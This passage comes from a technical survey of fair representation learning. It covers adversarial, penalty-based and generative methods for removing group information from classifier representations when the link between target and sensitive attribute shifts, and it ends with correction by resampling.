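The adversary reduces its loss L_A by predicting A from R, while the encoder increases L_A and keeps the task loss low. Training can alternate between updating the adversary and updating the other two networks, or it can update all three in one pass with gradient reversal. This method adds a layer between the encoder and adversary that leaves R unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass, so the adversary's updates reduce L_A while the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to increase it.

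LAFTR, the 2018 method of Madras and colleagues, alternates the updates and replaces the usual cross-entropy loss. For demographic parity, the adversary maximises one minus the sum of its error rates in the two groups. Any classifier on R could serve as an adversary by guessing one group for accepted people and the other for rejected people, and its value would then equal its parity gap. The best adversary's value is therefore at least as large as any classifier's parity gap. It equals the total variation distance between the two groups' representations, which is the limit on the parity gap given earlier.

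Averaging within groups also prevents an adversary from scoring well by always predicting the larger group. For equalized odds, the LAFTR adversary receives Y as well as R, and its objective averages the errors separately in each of the four combinations of target and group. This version aims for class-conditional independence and limits the equalized odds gap in the same way. Both limits hold only for the best possible adversary, and the one used in training may be much weaker.

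CFair, the method from *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, is class-conditional. It uses an adversary to align the groups within each target value, and it uses balanced errors so that small classes count as much as large ones. Learning Not to Learn, another early adversarial method, penalises a network when A can be predicted from its features. It does not condition on Y, so it is a marginal method.

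Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, combine a penalty with an adversary-like network. They use the Wasserstein dependency measure, which is the Wasserstein distance between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. The variables are a hidden layer of the classifier and a hidden layer of a separate network that predicts A. A third network, the critic, receives pairs of these layers, some from the same text and some shuffled between texts. It learns to score the same-text pairs above the shuffled ones, and the difference in average score, multiplied by a weight β, is the penalty. The program clips the critic's weights to between −0.01 and 0.01 to limit the critic's slope.

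The standard version targets marginal independence, while a variant that uses only correctly classified texts targets equal opportunity. Both need few group labels. With labels for 1% of a set of biographies, the network that predicts gender was 99% accurate. This network can also be trained on a different dataset, but the theory for that case assumes that P(A | X) is the same in both datasets. A dependence shift generally breaks that assumption, because Y is part of what predicts A.

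### When target and group nearly coincide

Both families have trouble when Y and A are almost the same variable in the training data. Take 1,000 records, with equal groups and equally many positives and negatives:

| Correlation | Group 1, Y=1 | Group 1, Y=0 | Group 0, Y=1 | Group 0, Y=0 | Best accuracy under parity | Most information about Y in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 60% | 0.47 bits |
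| 0.98 | 495 | 5 | 5 | 495 | 51% | 0.08 bits |

The last two columns follow from the limits given earlier for demographic parity and marginal independence. When the correlation between the target and the sensitive attribute is 0.98, a method that achieves marginal independence has to discard nearly all information about the target, so its classifier does little better than chance.

Zhou and colleagues work out a linear case that shows how much information is lost. The inputs are independent normal variables, Y depends on one direction in the input space and A on another, and the best fair representation is the first direction minus its component along the second. This representation keeps 36% of the variance of the target's signal if the two directions have a correlation of 0.8, but only 4% if the correlation is 0.98. Someone who receives only R cannot recover the lost signal, even if Y and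 A are independent at deployment.

Class-conditional independence allows an encoder to keep everything about Y, but it suffers from a lack of examples. At a correlation of 0.98, 495 positives in group 1 have to be compared with only five in group 0. A batch of 128 contains on average 0.64 people from each rare cell, and about half of all batches have nobody from a particular rare cell. At a correlation of 0.8, the average is 6.4 and empty cells are very uncommon.

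The rare cells barely affect the distance covariance penalty. If all positives in a batch belong to one group, every distance in A is zero, so the distance covariance is also zero, as if the encoder had achieved independence. Even when the rare group is present, the factor 4p²(1 − p)² is only 0.0004 at a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.03 at 0.8 and 0.25 for equal groups. LAFTR's equalized odds adversary instead gives all four cells equal weight, so the ten people in the rare cells determine half of its objective. A flexible adversary can memorise them, and the encoder then learns to disguise those ten individuals rather than the group.

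Increasing the weight on the fairness term does not make up for the missing examples. A validation set with a fifth of the records also reveals little, because it has only one person in each rare cell, so each error rate measured there is either 0 or 100%. The most direct remedy is more records from the rare cells. Some generative methods use extra unlabelled data instead.

### Suppressing the association instead of the group

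*FLAC* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) was designed for strongly biased images. It acts only on pairs of examples that contradict the association, meaning those with the same target but different groups, or different targets but the same group. In the 1,000 records above, these make up 18% of all pairs at a correlation of 0.8 and 2% at 0.98.

The method needs a second model whose representations reflect the group. It can be a classifier trained to predict A on another dataset, or simply an ordinary model that has absorbed the bias. The program then takes these steps:

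1. Compute the similarity of every pair under both models, as 1/(1 + distance).
2. Treat two examples as members of the same group if their similarity under the second model is above the midpoint between the highest and lowest similarities in the batch.
3. Keep only the contradicting pairs, and rescale their similarities under the main model so that they add up to 1 for each example.
4. Do the same with their dissimilarities (one minus the similarity) under the second model.
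5. Penalise the difference between the two sets of numbers, and add this to the task loss with a weight α.

As a result, the representations of people with the same target move closer together if the second model treats those people as different, and the representations of people with different targets move apart if it treats them as alike. The main model can keep group information that does not interfere with these changes.

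Sarridis and colleagues prove that a perfect solution makes the representation R independent of the sensitive attribute A, but their proof counts pairs as if every group were equally common within each target value. In biased data, A is correlated with the target Y, so a representation that matches people with the same target still reveals A through Y. The ideal R is therefore independent of A within each target class, but not marginally.

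Their experiment used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In the training data, most images had a background colour specific to their digit, but in the test data colour was unrelated to the digit. All three methods below used cross-entropy as the task loss.

| Share of training digits with the matching colour | Ordinary training | Learning Not to Learn | FLAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.8% | 86.0% | 96.9% |
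| 99.5% | 79.5% | 72.5% | 94.9% |
| 99.7% | 62.5% | 57.2% | 94.1% |
| 99.9% | 11.8% | 18.2% | 89.3% |

Adversarially removing colour gave lower accuracy than ordinary training, except at settings where ordinary training had fallen to about chance. This would be expected if removing colour also damages information about the digit, though unstable training may have contributed. At the most extreme setting, most of FLAC's advantage comes from its choice of pairs, since applying the same loss to all pairs gave 24.1% accuracy.

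FLAC still needs some counterexamples, so it cannot work at a correlation of 1. It is also less effective with batches of 32 or fewer and handles only one source of bias at a time. These digits are plentiful and easy to recognise, so a few counterexamples help more than ten patients would in a medical dataset.

### Why a stronger probe may recover the group

A low penalty or an adversary that fails to predict A does not show that R contains no information about A. An encoder can make the adversary fail by swapping the codes of the two groups. The adversary is then wrong every time, but reversing its guesses recovers A perfectly. Zhou and colleagues note that, in general, maximising the error in predicting A is not the same as removing information about A. Even when the encoder does not swap codes, it has been trained against only one adversary, with one architecture and a limited number of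 updates.

A representation can have a low maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between groups and still reveal the sensitive attribute. In 2018, Madras and colleagues measured MMD on health insurance data, with age over 70 as the sensitive attribute. A representation from ordinary training had an MMD of 0.011, and a separate network could predict the attribute from it with 78.7% accuracy. When they trained a representation with an adversary that saw only the classifier's outputs, MMD was about 300 times smaller, but the accuracy was still 78.7%. LAFTR, their adversarial method, had nearly the same MMD as that second representation but an accuracy of 76.1%. Always guessing the larger group gives about 74%.

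Cerrato and colleagues prove that if every layer of a deterministic network is one-to-one, R contains exactly as much information about A as the input did, because one could in principle run the layers backwards to recover the input. Activation functions like tanh and the sigmoid are one-to-one, but the common ReLU function is not, because it turns all negative numbers into zero. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs need not be one-to-one either, although it will rarely give two records exactly the same representation. The theorem also does not apply if the encoder adds randomness or R is coarsely rounded. To measure the effect in practice, they ran automated searches for the best probe on eight methods and six datasets, and concluded that deterministic methods without rounding have serious trouble removing sensitive information.

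Most deterministic encoders therefore make A hard to extract but do not delete it. *Deep Fair Learning* guarantees a limit on a new classifier's unfairness, but this limit grows with the classifier's complexity because a sufficiently sensitive classifier can amplify a small remaining difference between groups.

A penalty that leaves group information in the representation may still be good enough for a single classifier. In a collection of tweets labelled by sentiment and dialect, Leteno and colleagues raised a fairness score based on true positive rates from 61 to 91 out of 100, while a probe's accuracy in predicting dialect fell only from 88% to 87%. On the biographies, raising β from 0.1 to 100 lowered the probe's accuracy from 98% to 78% and balanced accuracy by 1.6 points. For a regulator worried about a hostile vendor, the relevant measure is the probe's result, not the fairness score.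 If the aim is class-conditional independence, the probe has to predict the sensitive attribute separately within each target value.

### Continuous attributes

Many methods need categories, so users must divide a continuous attribute such as age into bands. A boundary at 50 puts people aged 49 and 51 in different groups but people aged 51 and 80 in the same one. Kong and colleagues warn that the choice of bands can strongly affect the result. Without bands, almost nobody shares an exact value of A, so it is hard to estimate the distribution of R at that value. They solve this by giving more weight to people with similar values of A, and then average the distance between each estimated distribution and the overall distribution of R.

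Distance covariance works with continuous attributes without modification. An adversary can predict age directly, but the usual squared error only detects differences in average age, a limitation that Sadeghi and colleagues discuss. Suppose that R is 1 for people aged 20 and 80, in equal numbers, and 0 for people aged 50. The average age is 50 in both groups, so the adversary's best prediction is always 50 and R does not improve it. The encoder appears to have hidden age, although R separates the 50-year-olds from everyone else.

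### Stability and tuning

Penalties with a fixed formula avoid training two networks against each other, which can make their results steadier. In *Deep Fair Learning*, the equalized odds measure on the tweets, which have a base-rate gap of 0.6 in training, had a standard deviation across runs of 0.5 points with the penalty, compared with 2.3 for CFair and 4.5 for a version of LAFTR. But on several tasks with face images, the penalty's results varied about as much as those of the adversarial methods.

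Every method needs tuning on each new dataset. *Deep Fair Learning* combines its weights into one number α, the weight on accuracy, and the best value ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across five datasets. On biographies with 28 occupations, lowering α from 0.7 to 0.1 reduced the gap in true positive rates from 9.4 to 4.8 points but also reduced accuracy from 78% to 49%. FLAC's weight ranged from 110 to 100,000. The Wasserstein method also requires choosing the critic's learning rate, number of updates and clipping value, as well as the layer to penalize. When Leteno and colleagues applied the penalty to the output layer instead of the last hidden layer, the fairness score on the tweets dropped from 91 to 70.

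The rule for choosing among trained models can also select a poor model. Leteno and colleagues picked the model closest to an ideal point of high accuracy and high fairness. At β = 0.1, this selected a classifier from the start of training, with a fairness score of 99.5 and a balanced accuracy of 50.4%, because a model that has learned nothing treats everyone alike. *Deep Fair Learning* avoids this by considering only models with at least 95% of the accuracy of ordinary training, if any exist. This threshold suits moderate correlations, but when Y and A nearly coincide, it rules out every model that comes close to parity.

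### How the failures show in training

| Failure | What the training log shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder shrinks R | The penalty and the average length of R fall together | Rescale R to unit variance and compute the penalty again |
| The adversary is too weak | Its accuracy stays at chance from early on | Freeze the encoder and train a larger probe from scratch |
| The encoder keeps swapping codes | The adversary's accuracy swings, at times well below chance | Give the adversary more updates per encoder update |
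| Marginal removal erases the target | The task loss rises as the penalty falls | Compare accuracy with the limit of 1 − \|c\|/2 for equal groups |
| Rare cells are missing from batches | The class-conditional penalty is often exactly zero for one target value | Count the members of each cell in every batch |
| The adversary memorises rare cells | It is accurate on their training records and near chance on new ones | Repeat with other random seeds and compare error rates in those cells |

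## Generative methods that separate group information from the rest

When the target Y and the sensitive attribute A nearly coincide in the labelled data, there are too few counterexamples for a penalty or an adversary to separate the features related to Y from those related to A. Generative methods can also use other data, because much of their training needs no target labels. They learn to reconstruct or generate whole inputs and assign whatever depends on A to one part of the model, so that a classifier can use the rest.

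### Giving group information its own place

An autoencoder consists of an encoder that turns an input into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the input from the code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a distribution over codes, and training keeps that distribution close to a fixed one, usually a standard normal. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, gave the decoder A as a separate input. Their basic model maximises

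E[log p(x | R, A)] − KL(q(R | x, A) ‖ p(R)),

where q is the encoder's distribution, p(R) is the fixed one, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the first is from the second. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second makes it costly to store information in the representation R. Since the decoder already has A, storing A in R adds a cost and improves nothing.

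This separation works less well when Y and A are correlated. Louizos and colleagues warn that an encoder trained without target labels can then produce a representation that is random with respect to Y. They therefore include Y in training, but the label can bring group information back into R, so they also penalize the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups' representations. The resulting method is marginal, and its encoder requires A as input for every new person.

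FFVAE, the flexibly fair variational autoencoder of Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, needs A only during training. It splits the code into a part R to keep and a group part G, with one coordinate G_j for each sensitive attribute A_j. Training maximises

E[log p(x | R, G) + α · log p(A | G)] − γ · KL(q(R, G) ‖ q(R) · Π_j q(G_j)) − KL(q(R, G | x) ‖ p(R, G)).

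The α term makes each G_j predict its attribute, and the γ term makes the parts independent. An adversary estimates the γ term by trying to distinguish real codes from codes whose parts come from different people. To make a classifier fair by sex, a user drops the coordinate for sex or replaces it with noise. Dropping the coordinates for both sex and age also covers combinations such as older women.

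When Y and A are dependent, the γ term penalises even the correct separation, in which R records exactly Y and G records exactly A. In the running example's training data, these two parts share 0.12 bits, and at a correlation of 0.98 they share 0.92 bits. Penalising this overlap pushes the model away from the correct separation. *README* (2020) found that FFVAE's group part captures some information about the target, and proposed a variant that separates the two explicitly. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) requires only conditional independence, meaning that the two parts share no further information once we know the value of one attribute. The correct separation meets this requirement at any correlation.

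### Null-sampling and the representative set

Kehrenberg and colleagues designed null-sampling for training data in which Y and A almost coincide. Their method adds a second dataset, the representative set, which resembles the deployment population and includes A but not Y. They argue that such data are often available, since demographic information can come from a census or an electoral roll. A mortgage lender could also use the applications it rejected.

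The representative set matters because Y and A are nearly independent in it, as they are at deployment, although Y is not recorded. A marginal method trained on this set can therefore, in principle, keep all the information about Y, which is impossible on the labelled data. If the base-rate gap c in the representative set were 0.4 instead of zero, the method would lose at least 0.12 bits, as calculated earlier.

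The objective is

min over f, max over h: E[−log p(X)] − λ · L_A(h(R), A),

where f is the generative model, and h and L_A are the adversary and its loss, as before. The minimax formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign on log p(X), which would train the model to make its own data improbable. With the sign corrected, this is the adversarial objective from the previous section with −log p(X) in place of the task loss. Null-sampling is therefore an adversarial method too, and it even uses gradient reversal. The generative term requires the model to preserve the whole input, including whatever a later task may need.

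Training has two stages:

1. Train f and h on the representative set, then freeze f.
2. Encode the labelled training set with f, discard the group part and train any classifier to predict Y from R.

At deployment, f encodes each new input in the same way, without needing A.

Kehrenberg and colleagues built two versions. One, a conditional autoencoder, resembles the 2015 model in that its decoder receives R and a label for A. A label can encode only a simple difference, but gender affects a face in many ways that vary from person to person. The encoder therefore has to put some of this information into R for a good reconstruction, while the adversarial training is meant to remove it.

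The second version uses an invertible network, which turns each input into a code of the same size and can run backwards to recover the input exactly:

f(x) = [R, G] and x = f⁻¹([R, G])

A one-to-one network assigns each input an exact probability, calculated from a standard normal distribution over codes and a correction for how much the network stretches the space around that input. It needs no reconstruction loss because it cannot lose information, only move it between R and G. Cerrato and colleagues' theorem that one-to-one networks keep all information about A applies to the full code, but the classifier receives only R, which can contain no group information.

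To see what remains after removal, the program sets the group part to zero and runs the network backwards:

x_R = f⁻¹([R, 0])

These methods set G to zero, the average value of each coordinate under the normal distribution. The conditional autoencoder instead replaces the label for A with a vector of zeros. A person can then compare the output image with the original. Setting R to zero instead of G shows what the model has stored in G.

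The size of G has to be right. For CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs, the code contains 12,288 numbers, and only a few of them should belong to G:

| Numbers in G | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 5 or 10 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

If G is too small, group information stays in R and the classifier does no better than after ordinary training. If G is too large, it also takes in information about the target. Kehrenberg and colleagues conclude that the model is not overly sensitive to this choice, but someone without unbiased target labels could easily choose a size that doesn't work. They suggest choosing the size by checking how well a classifier predicts A on held-out representative data. Their appendix describes predicting A from G, apparently by mistake, since G is supposed to reveal A. The classifier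 should instead predict A from R. If it does better than chance, G needs to be larger, and if it does not, a smaller G is worth trying.

They used five adversaries for the digit images and ten for CelebA to stop the encoder from merely evading one. After each epoch, every adversary had a 20% or 33% chance of being reset to random weights.

### Three experiments with null-sampling

The digit experiment in 2020 gave each digit its own colour in the training set and random colours in the representative and test sets. Both versions removed almost all colour. The conditional autoencoder was slightly more accurate than the invertible network when every image of a digit had exactly the same colour. As the shades varied more, the autoencoder got worse, because its label for A gives only the average colour, while the invertible network's accuracy stayed steady. Learning Not to Learn, the adversarial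 method that did poorly on coloured digits in the previous section, was also less accurate than ordinary training in this experiment, except when the shades did not vary.

Kehrenberg and colleagues also tried a representative set of coloured letters, Japanese characters and items of clothing, with no digits. Both the invertible network and the conditional autoencoder did worse with this set. The invertible network kept nearly all of each digit's shape, while the autoencoder sometimes turned one digit into another.

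In the CelebA experiment, the target was whether a person was smiling and the sensitive attribute was gender. A mixing factor η set the bias of the training set. At η = 0, the set contained only people whose Y and A matched, with both coded as +1 or −1. Larger values added a fraction 2η of the people whose Y and A did not match. At η = 0.5 the training set was an ordinary sample, and at η = 1 it contained only mismatches. If all four combinations start out equally common, the base-rate gap for η up to 0.5 is

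c = (1 − 2η) / (1 + 2η),

so the running example's gap of 0.4 corresponds to a mixing factor of about 0.21. The test set was always an ordinary sample.

| Training set | Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0 | Ordinary training | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| η = 0 | Learning Not to Learn | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| η = 0 | Conditional autoencoder | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
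| η = 0 | Invertible network | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| η = 1 | Ordinary training | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| η = 1 | Learning Not to Learn | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| η = 1 | Conditional autoencoder | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| η = 1 | Invertible network | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Null-sampling made a large difference. Ordinary training had mostly learned to recognise gender, and Learning Not to Learn achieved parity, but with accuracy close to chance. Neither version of null-sampling removed gender completely, though. The conditional autoencoder had smaller gaps than the invertible version on every measure and was only one point less accurate, despite the arguments for invertibility.

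The parity gaps are misleading here. For both versions, they are smaller than the average of the two error-rate gaps at η = 0 and larger at η = 1. A base-rate gap of about 0.14 in the test set would explain this. At 82% accuracy, such a gap produces a difference in acceptance rates of about 0.09, which partly cancels the remaining bias at η = 0 and adds to it at η = 1. The error-rate gaps therefore better measure how much gender information the classifier still used.

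When the training bias was mild, null-sampling reduced accuracy slightly on CelebA and made predictions fairer. The results on Adult, the census data, were similar. Null-sampling was less accurate than ordinary training at mixing factors (η) near 0.5, but it matched or exceeded ordinary training as the bias grew, and it was generally fairer throughout. The lower accuracy near 0.5 fits the futility theorem of Jones and colleagues, since the training and test distributions are the same at η = 0.5. Most of Adult's columns are categorical, which invertible networks handle poorly, so a separate autoencoder first converted them into continuous numbers.

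The decoded CelebA images show that the model removed more than gender. Make-up and hair length often changed, skin became lighter when the original was a man, and glasses often disappeared when the original was a woman. These attributes are correlated with gender in the representative set, and the label for A does not specify which of them count as gender. Kehrenberg and colleagues avoided "wearing lipstick" as a target for this reason. The model can use the representative set to separate gender from smiling only because the two are nearly independent in that set. A later user whose target is correlated with gender in the set will lose information about that target.

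### Learning from several domains when deployment is unknown

An organisation with no sample from its deployment population may have labelled data from several domains, such as different places or periods. It can try to learn how the data change between domains and prepare for further changes of the same kind. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a framework that assumes a function G(X, e), which turns an underlying image X into its appearance in domain e. The framework's theory covers only changes in the inputs. Zhao and colleagues extended the framework to dependence shifts in 2023 with FDDG, also called FEDORA.

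FDDG encodes an image into three factors: a semantic factor for the target, a sensitive factor for the group and a style factor for the domain. For each training example, the program then takes these steps:

1. Keep the semantic factor and the target label.
2. Draw a new sensitive factor and a new style factor at random, and decode all three into a synthetic image.
3. Use a classifier trained on the sensitive factors to assign the synthetic image a group.
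4. Penalise the main classifier if its predictions for the two images differ, or if it violates demographic parity on the real or synthetic images.

Zhao and colleagues describe the dependence between Y and A in the synthetic domains as arbitrary. But the program draws the sensitive factor independently of Y, so the expected gap is always zero.

The method assumes that the semantic and sensitive factors mean the same thing in every domain and that P(Y | X, A) does not change. The second assumption fails in the running example, where a person in group 1 whose score lies halfway between a typical positive and a typical negative has a 70% chance of being positive in training and a 50% chance at test. The assumption is reasonable when the input practically determines the target, as with a clearly written digit, but not for an ambiguous X-ray.

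The two penalties also conflict. A classifier whose predictions don't change with the sensitive or style factors can depend only on the semantic factor. If the factors are correct, it satisfies equalized odds, and its parity gap in each domain is |c| · (TPR − FPR). The parity penalty pushes this gap toward zero even in domains where c is not zero. FDDG allows some violation of both constraints and raises the weight of whichever one exceeds its tolerance, which produces a compromise.

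Zhao and colleagues prove that the parity gap in an unseen domain is at most

average gap in the training domains + √2 · (distance to the nearest training domain) + √2 · (largest distance between training domains).

The distance is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the joint distributions of X, Y and A. With the running example's training data as the only training domain, it is 0.145, so the bound for the parity rule is 0.205. The actual gap at test is 0.20. If all the training images are photographs and the new domain consists of sketches, the distributions hardly overlap, so the distance approaches its maximum of 0.83 and the bound exceeds 1, which guarantees nothing.

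FDDG was compared with 19 other methods on four datasets, leaving out one domain at a time. On FairFace, a set of 108,501 face images with seven racial groups as domains, the target was age 50 or over and the sensitive attribute was gender. Fairness was measured by a demographic parity score, apparently the smaller acceptance rate divided by the larger, with 1 as the best value. Compared with ordinary training, FDDG raised the average fairness score from 0.51 to 0.70 and accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4%. Its fairness score varied widely between domains, from 0.94 for Black faces to 0.52 for white faces. Another test used 90,000 photographs from three periods, and the task was to tell indoor from outdoor scenes. The sensitive attribute was the continent where the photograph was taken, rather than a trait of anyone in it. There the fairness score rose from 0.80 to 0.92 and accuracy from 68.8% to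 83.1%.

*Learning Fair Invariant Representations under Covariate and Correlation Shifts Simultaneously* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents FLAIR, which separates only content from style. It represents the content by its similarity to a set of prototypes, as Zemel and colleagues did in 2013, and penalises differences in how often the groups use each prototype. Unlike the 2013 method, FLAIR fits separate prototypes for each group, so the model needs A as an input at deployment. Two groups can also use their prototypes equally often while the prototypes themselves differ, so a zero penalty doesn't make R independent of A.

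| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, FLAIR | Parity gap, ordinary training | Parity gap, FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated, coloured digits | 96.6% | 91.9% | 0.221 | 0.157 |
| New York police stops, 2011 | 62.6% | 60.7% | 0.113 | 0.073 |
| FairFace, age over 60 | 94.1% | 97.1% | 0.026 | 0.007 |

On the first two datasets, fairness improved but accuracy fell. On FairFace both improved, but the gap was small to begin with because few people in the images are over 60. When acceptance rates are this low, their ratio can be far from 1 even if the gap is tiny, which may be why FairFace looks much less fair in the FDDG results.

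Both papers report the dependence between Y and A in each domain, but these numbers do not appear to be base-rate gaps. The FDDG paper lists 0.91 for Black faces. If that were the base-rate gap |c|, Zhao and Gordon's bound would rule out FDDG's combination of 94% accuracy and near-parity on those images, unless one gender made up at most 7% of them. The number is more plausibly a ratio of base rates, which would mean that Y and A are almost unassociated. Li and colleagues set the correlation to 0.8 for digits rotated by 15 degrees, yet a classifier with 98% accuracy had a parity gap of only 0.32 on them. A nearly perfect classifier's parity gap has to be close to |c|, so the base-rate gap was probably about 0.3. Measuring how these methods respond to a dependence shift would require recomputing c from the data.

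FLAIR and FDDG were also among the six methods that Lin and colleagues tested on faces in an unfamiliar image style. Splitting content from style evidently did not prevent the parity gaps reported earlier.

### Generating counterfactual images

Image generators may offer a more direct remedy. If a developer could include one version of each person in each group, with the same target, Y and A would become independent in the training set. In the running example, the 350 positives in group 1 would add 350 synthetic positives to group 0. Doing the same for the other three cells would bring all four to 500 people.

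This requires an edit that changes only A and what A causes. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) calls a perfect edit impossible in practice. To approximate one, the researchers changed the sex of people in face images by giving text instructions to a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They filtered out poor results automatically, and annotators then checked whether the remaining edits had changed sex correctly and preserved other attributes, such as blond or grey hair.

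Such checks are necessary because generators learn the same associations that the developer wants to break. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) points out that a text prompt does not specify which attributes cause which, so the model relies on correlations in its training data, and even a minor edit can bring unwanted changes. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) demonstrated this with chest X-rays, where changing the medical finding also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex. The cause was guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the requested change but can amplify other attributes too. Using separate guidance for different attributes reduced these side effects and changed the finding at least as well as standard guidance did.

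Synthetic images that change more than the sensitive attribute can be worse than no synthetic images. If turning a man's X-ray into a woman's also weakens the signs of pneumonia, the new image has the wrong label, and the classifier learns a new association between sex and disease. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) warns that generated variants can introduce spurious correlations into a classifier meant to be fairer. It proposes adversarial changes to the original photograph that vary gender-related features but preserve the person's overall appearance.

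Generated images can also help without counterfactual edits. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023) trained diffusion models on labelled images from one source and unlabelled images from any domain, then added the generated images to the classifier's training data. The unlabelled images serve a similar purpose to the representative set, since they can come from the hospital where the classifier will run.

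The clearest recent gains concern image backgrounds rather than people. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, cut out the main object in each image, used a diffusion model to generate four new backgrounds for it, and trained an encoder to give all versions of the same object similar representations. On Waterbirds, a benchmark in which water birds mostly appear over water, accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background rose from 70.8% with ordinary training to 92.5%. An older method that puts more weight on the worst group reached 91.6% without generated images. The advantage over that method was larger on MetaShift, a benchmark of objects in changing contexts (81.7% against 67.1%). Without the step that aligns the versions, accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, so the generated images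 alone did not produce the full gain.

These results may not carry over to faces or X-rays. A mask can separate a bird from the lake behind it and leave the bird's pixels unchanged. A person's sex can't be masked off from the rest of the face in this way, so the generator has to alter the same pixels that contain the target.

### What each method needs, and what it cannot guarantee

The choice between these methods depends largely on what data a developer can get:

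| Method | Needed besides one labelled training set | Needs A at deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Variational fair autoencoder | Nothing | Yes |
| FFVAE | Nothing | No |
| Null-sampling | A representative set with A recorded | No |
| FDDG | Further domains with Y and A recorded | No |
| FLAIR | Further domains with Y and A recorded | Yes |
| Counterfactual images | An image editor and people to check its output | No |

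Even with the right data, a model can meet its objective and still separate the information wrongly. Suppose half the people in a representative set are smiling, half are women, and the two attributes are independent. An invertible network could store gender in G and smiling in R. It could also store gender in G and use R to record only whether someone is either a smiling woman or an unsmiling man. Both codes allow exact reconstruction and make R independent of gender, so the null-sampling objective does not favor the first.

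With the second code, R alone contains no information about smiling, but R and G together do. This contradicts Kehrenberg and colleagues' argument that R must contain the information about Y if G does not. If the labelled training set contains only smiling women and unsmiling men, this part of R is the same for everyone, so a classifier can learn nothing from it.

The CelebA results suggest that networks usually find something close to the first code, probably because it is simpler, but the objective does not guarantee this. Creager and colleagues cite earlier researchers who concluded from experiments that reliably separating attributes requires built-in assumptions and possibly extra labels. For null-sampling, a few hundred target labels in the representative set would be enough to detect the second code, because under that code a classifier trained on R would predict smiling no better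 than chance.

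## Correcting for a known change by resampling or by new thresholds

A developer can use a few hundred target labels from the deployment population to estimate the new base-rate gap c, as well as to check a representation. Knowing c often lets the developer repair an existing method instead of designing a new one. The developer can resample the training data to match the new gap and retrain, or keep the model, correct its scores and move its thresholds. Both repairs rely on P(X | Y, A) staying fixed.

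### Resampling the training data to the new gap

Roh and colleagues adjust the data before any fair training begins. They give each combination of target and group a new share w′ of the training data, so that the gap matches deployment and the shares change as little as possible:

minimise Σ (w′_ya − w_ya)²

subject to α ≤ w′₁₁/(w′₁₁ + w′₀₁) − w′₁₀/(w′₁₀ + w′₀₀) ≤ β

The first index is the target and the second is the group, so the two fractions are the new base rates. The interval from α to β contains the estimated gap, and α equals β if the developer knows the gap exactly. Further constraints require the shares to add up to 1 and limit the change in both the overall share of positives and the share of group 1 to a small tolerance, 0.1 in the experiments.

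The fractions make this problem non-convex, so Roh and colleagues solve an easier convex problem that approximates it (a semidefinite relaxation). But if the overall share of positives and the group shares stay fixed, nobody needs a solver. Only one cell is then free to vary, and the covariance formula from the first section gives its share:

w′₁₁ = P(Y=1)P(A=1) + P(A=1)P(A=0) · c

The other three follow by subtraction. Suppose the gap in the running example falls from 0.4 to 0.1:

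| | Group 1, Y=1 | Group 1, Y=0 | Group 0, Y=1 | Group 0, Y=0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training share | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| New share | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| Weight (new share / old share) | 0.79 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.79 |

This solution would be the same if the overall share of positives and the group shares could vary, because changing them would move the cells further from their original sizes.

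The program draws a new training set with these weights and passes it to any fair training method. If P(X | Y, A) is the same at deployment and the four cells have the right sizes, the new training set has the deployment distribution and the i.i.d. assumption holds again. Matching c alone does not guarantee the right sizes, because base rates of 0.25 and 0.15 also have a gap of 0.1. A developer who knows both new base rates and the group shares can set all four cells directly.

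When an encoder is trained towards marginal independence, resampling gives each group the mix of positives and negatives it will have after the change, so training aligns the groups' distributions under that new mix. Class-conditional independence does not depend on how many examples have each combination of target and sensitive attribute, so resampling mainly gives the rare combinations more weight.

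Unequal weights make a sample less informative. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σ weights)² / Σ weights². Weights of 0.79 and 1.5 reduce the effective size of a sample of 1,000 records to about 900. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.98, reweighting to a gap of zero gives each of the ten people in the rare cells a weight of 50, which reduces the effective size of the 1,000 records to about 40.

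A partial correction can therefore work better than a full one. In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, Asiaee and Aryan derive a bound on the expected loss when only group shares change. The group weights that minimise this bound lie between the training shares and the deployment shares, and approach the deployment shares as the amount of data grows. They chose the weights for partial correction by cross-validation. With 500 training records from Adult, about five of them from women, and test data with equally many women and men, accuracy was 82.1% without correction, 81.3% with full correction and 82.3% with partial correction. Results with full correction also varied about four times as much between runs as those with partial correction. It is plausible that the result extends to the four cells, but the proof does not cover them.

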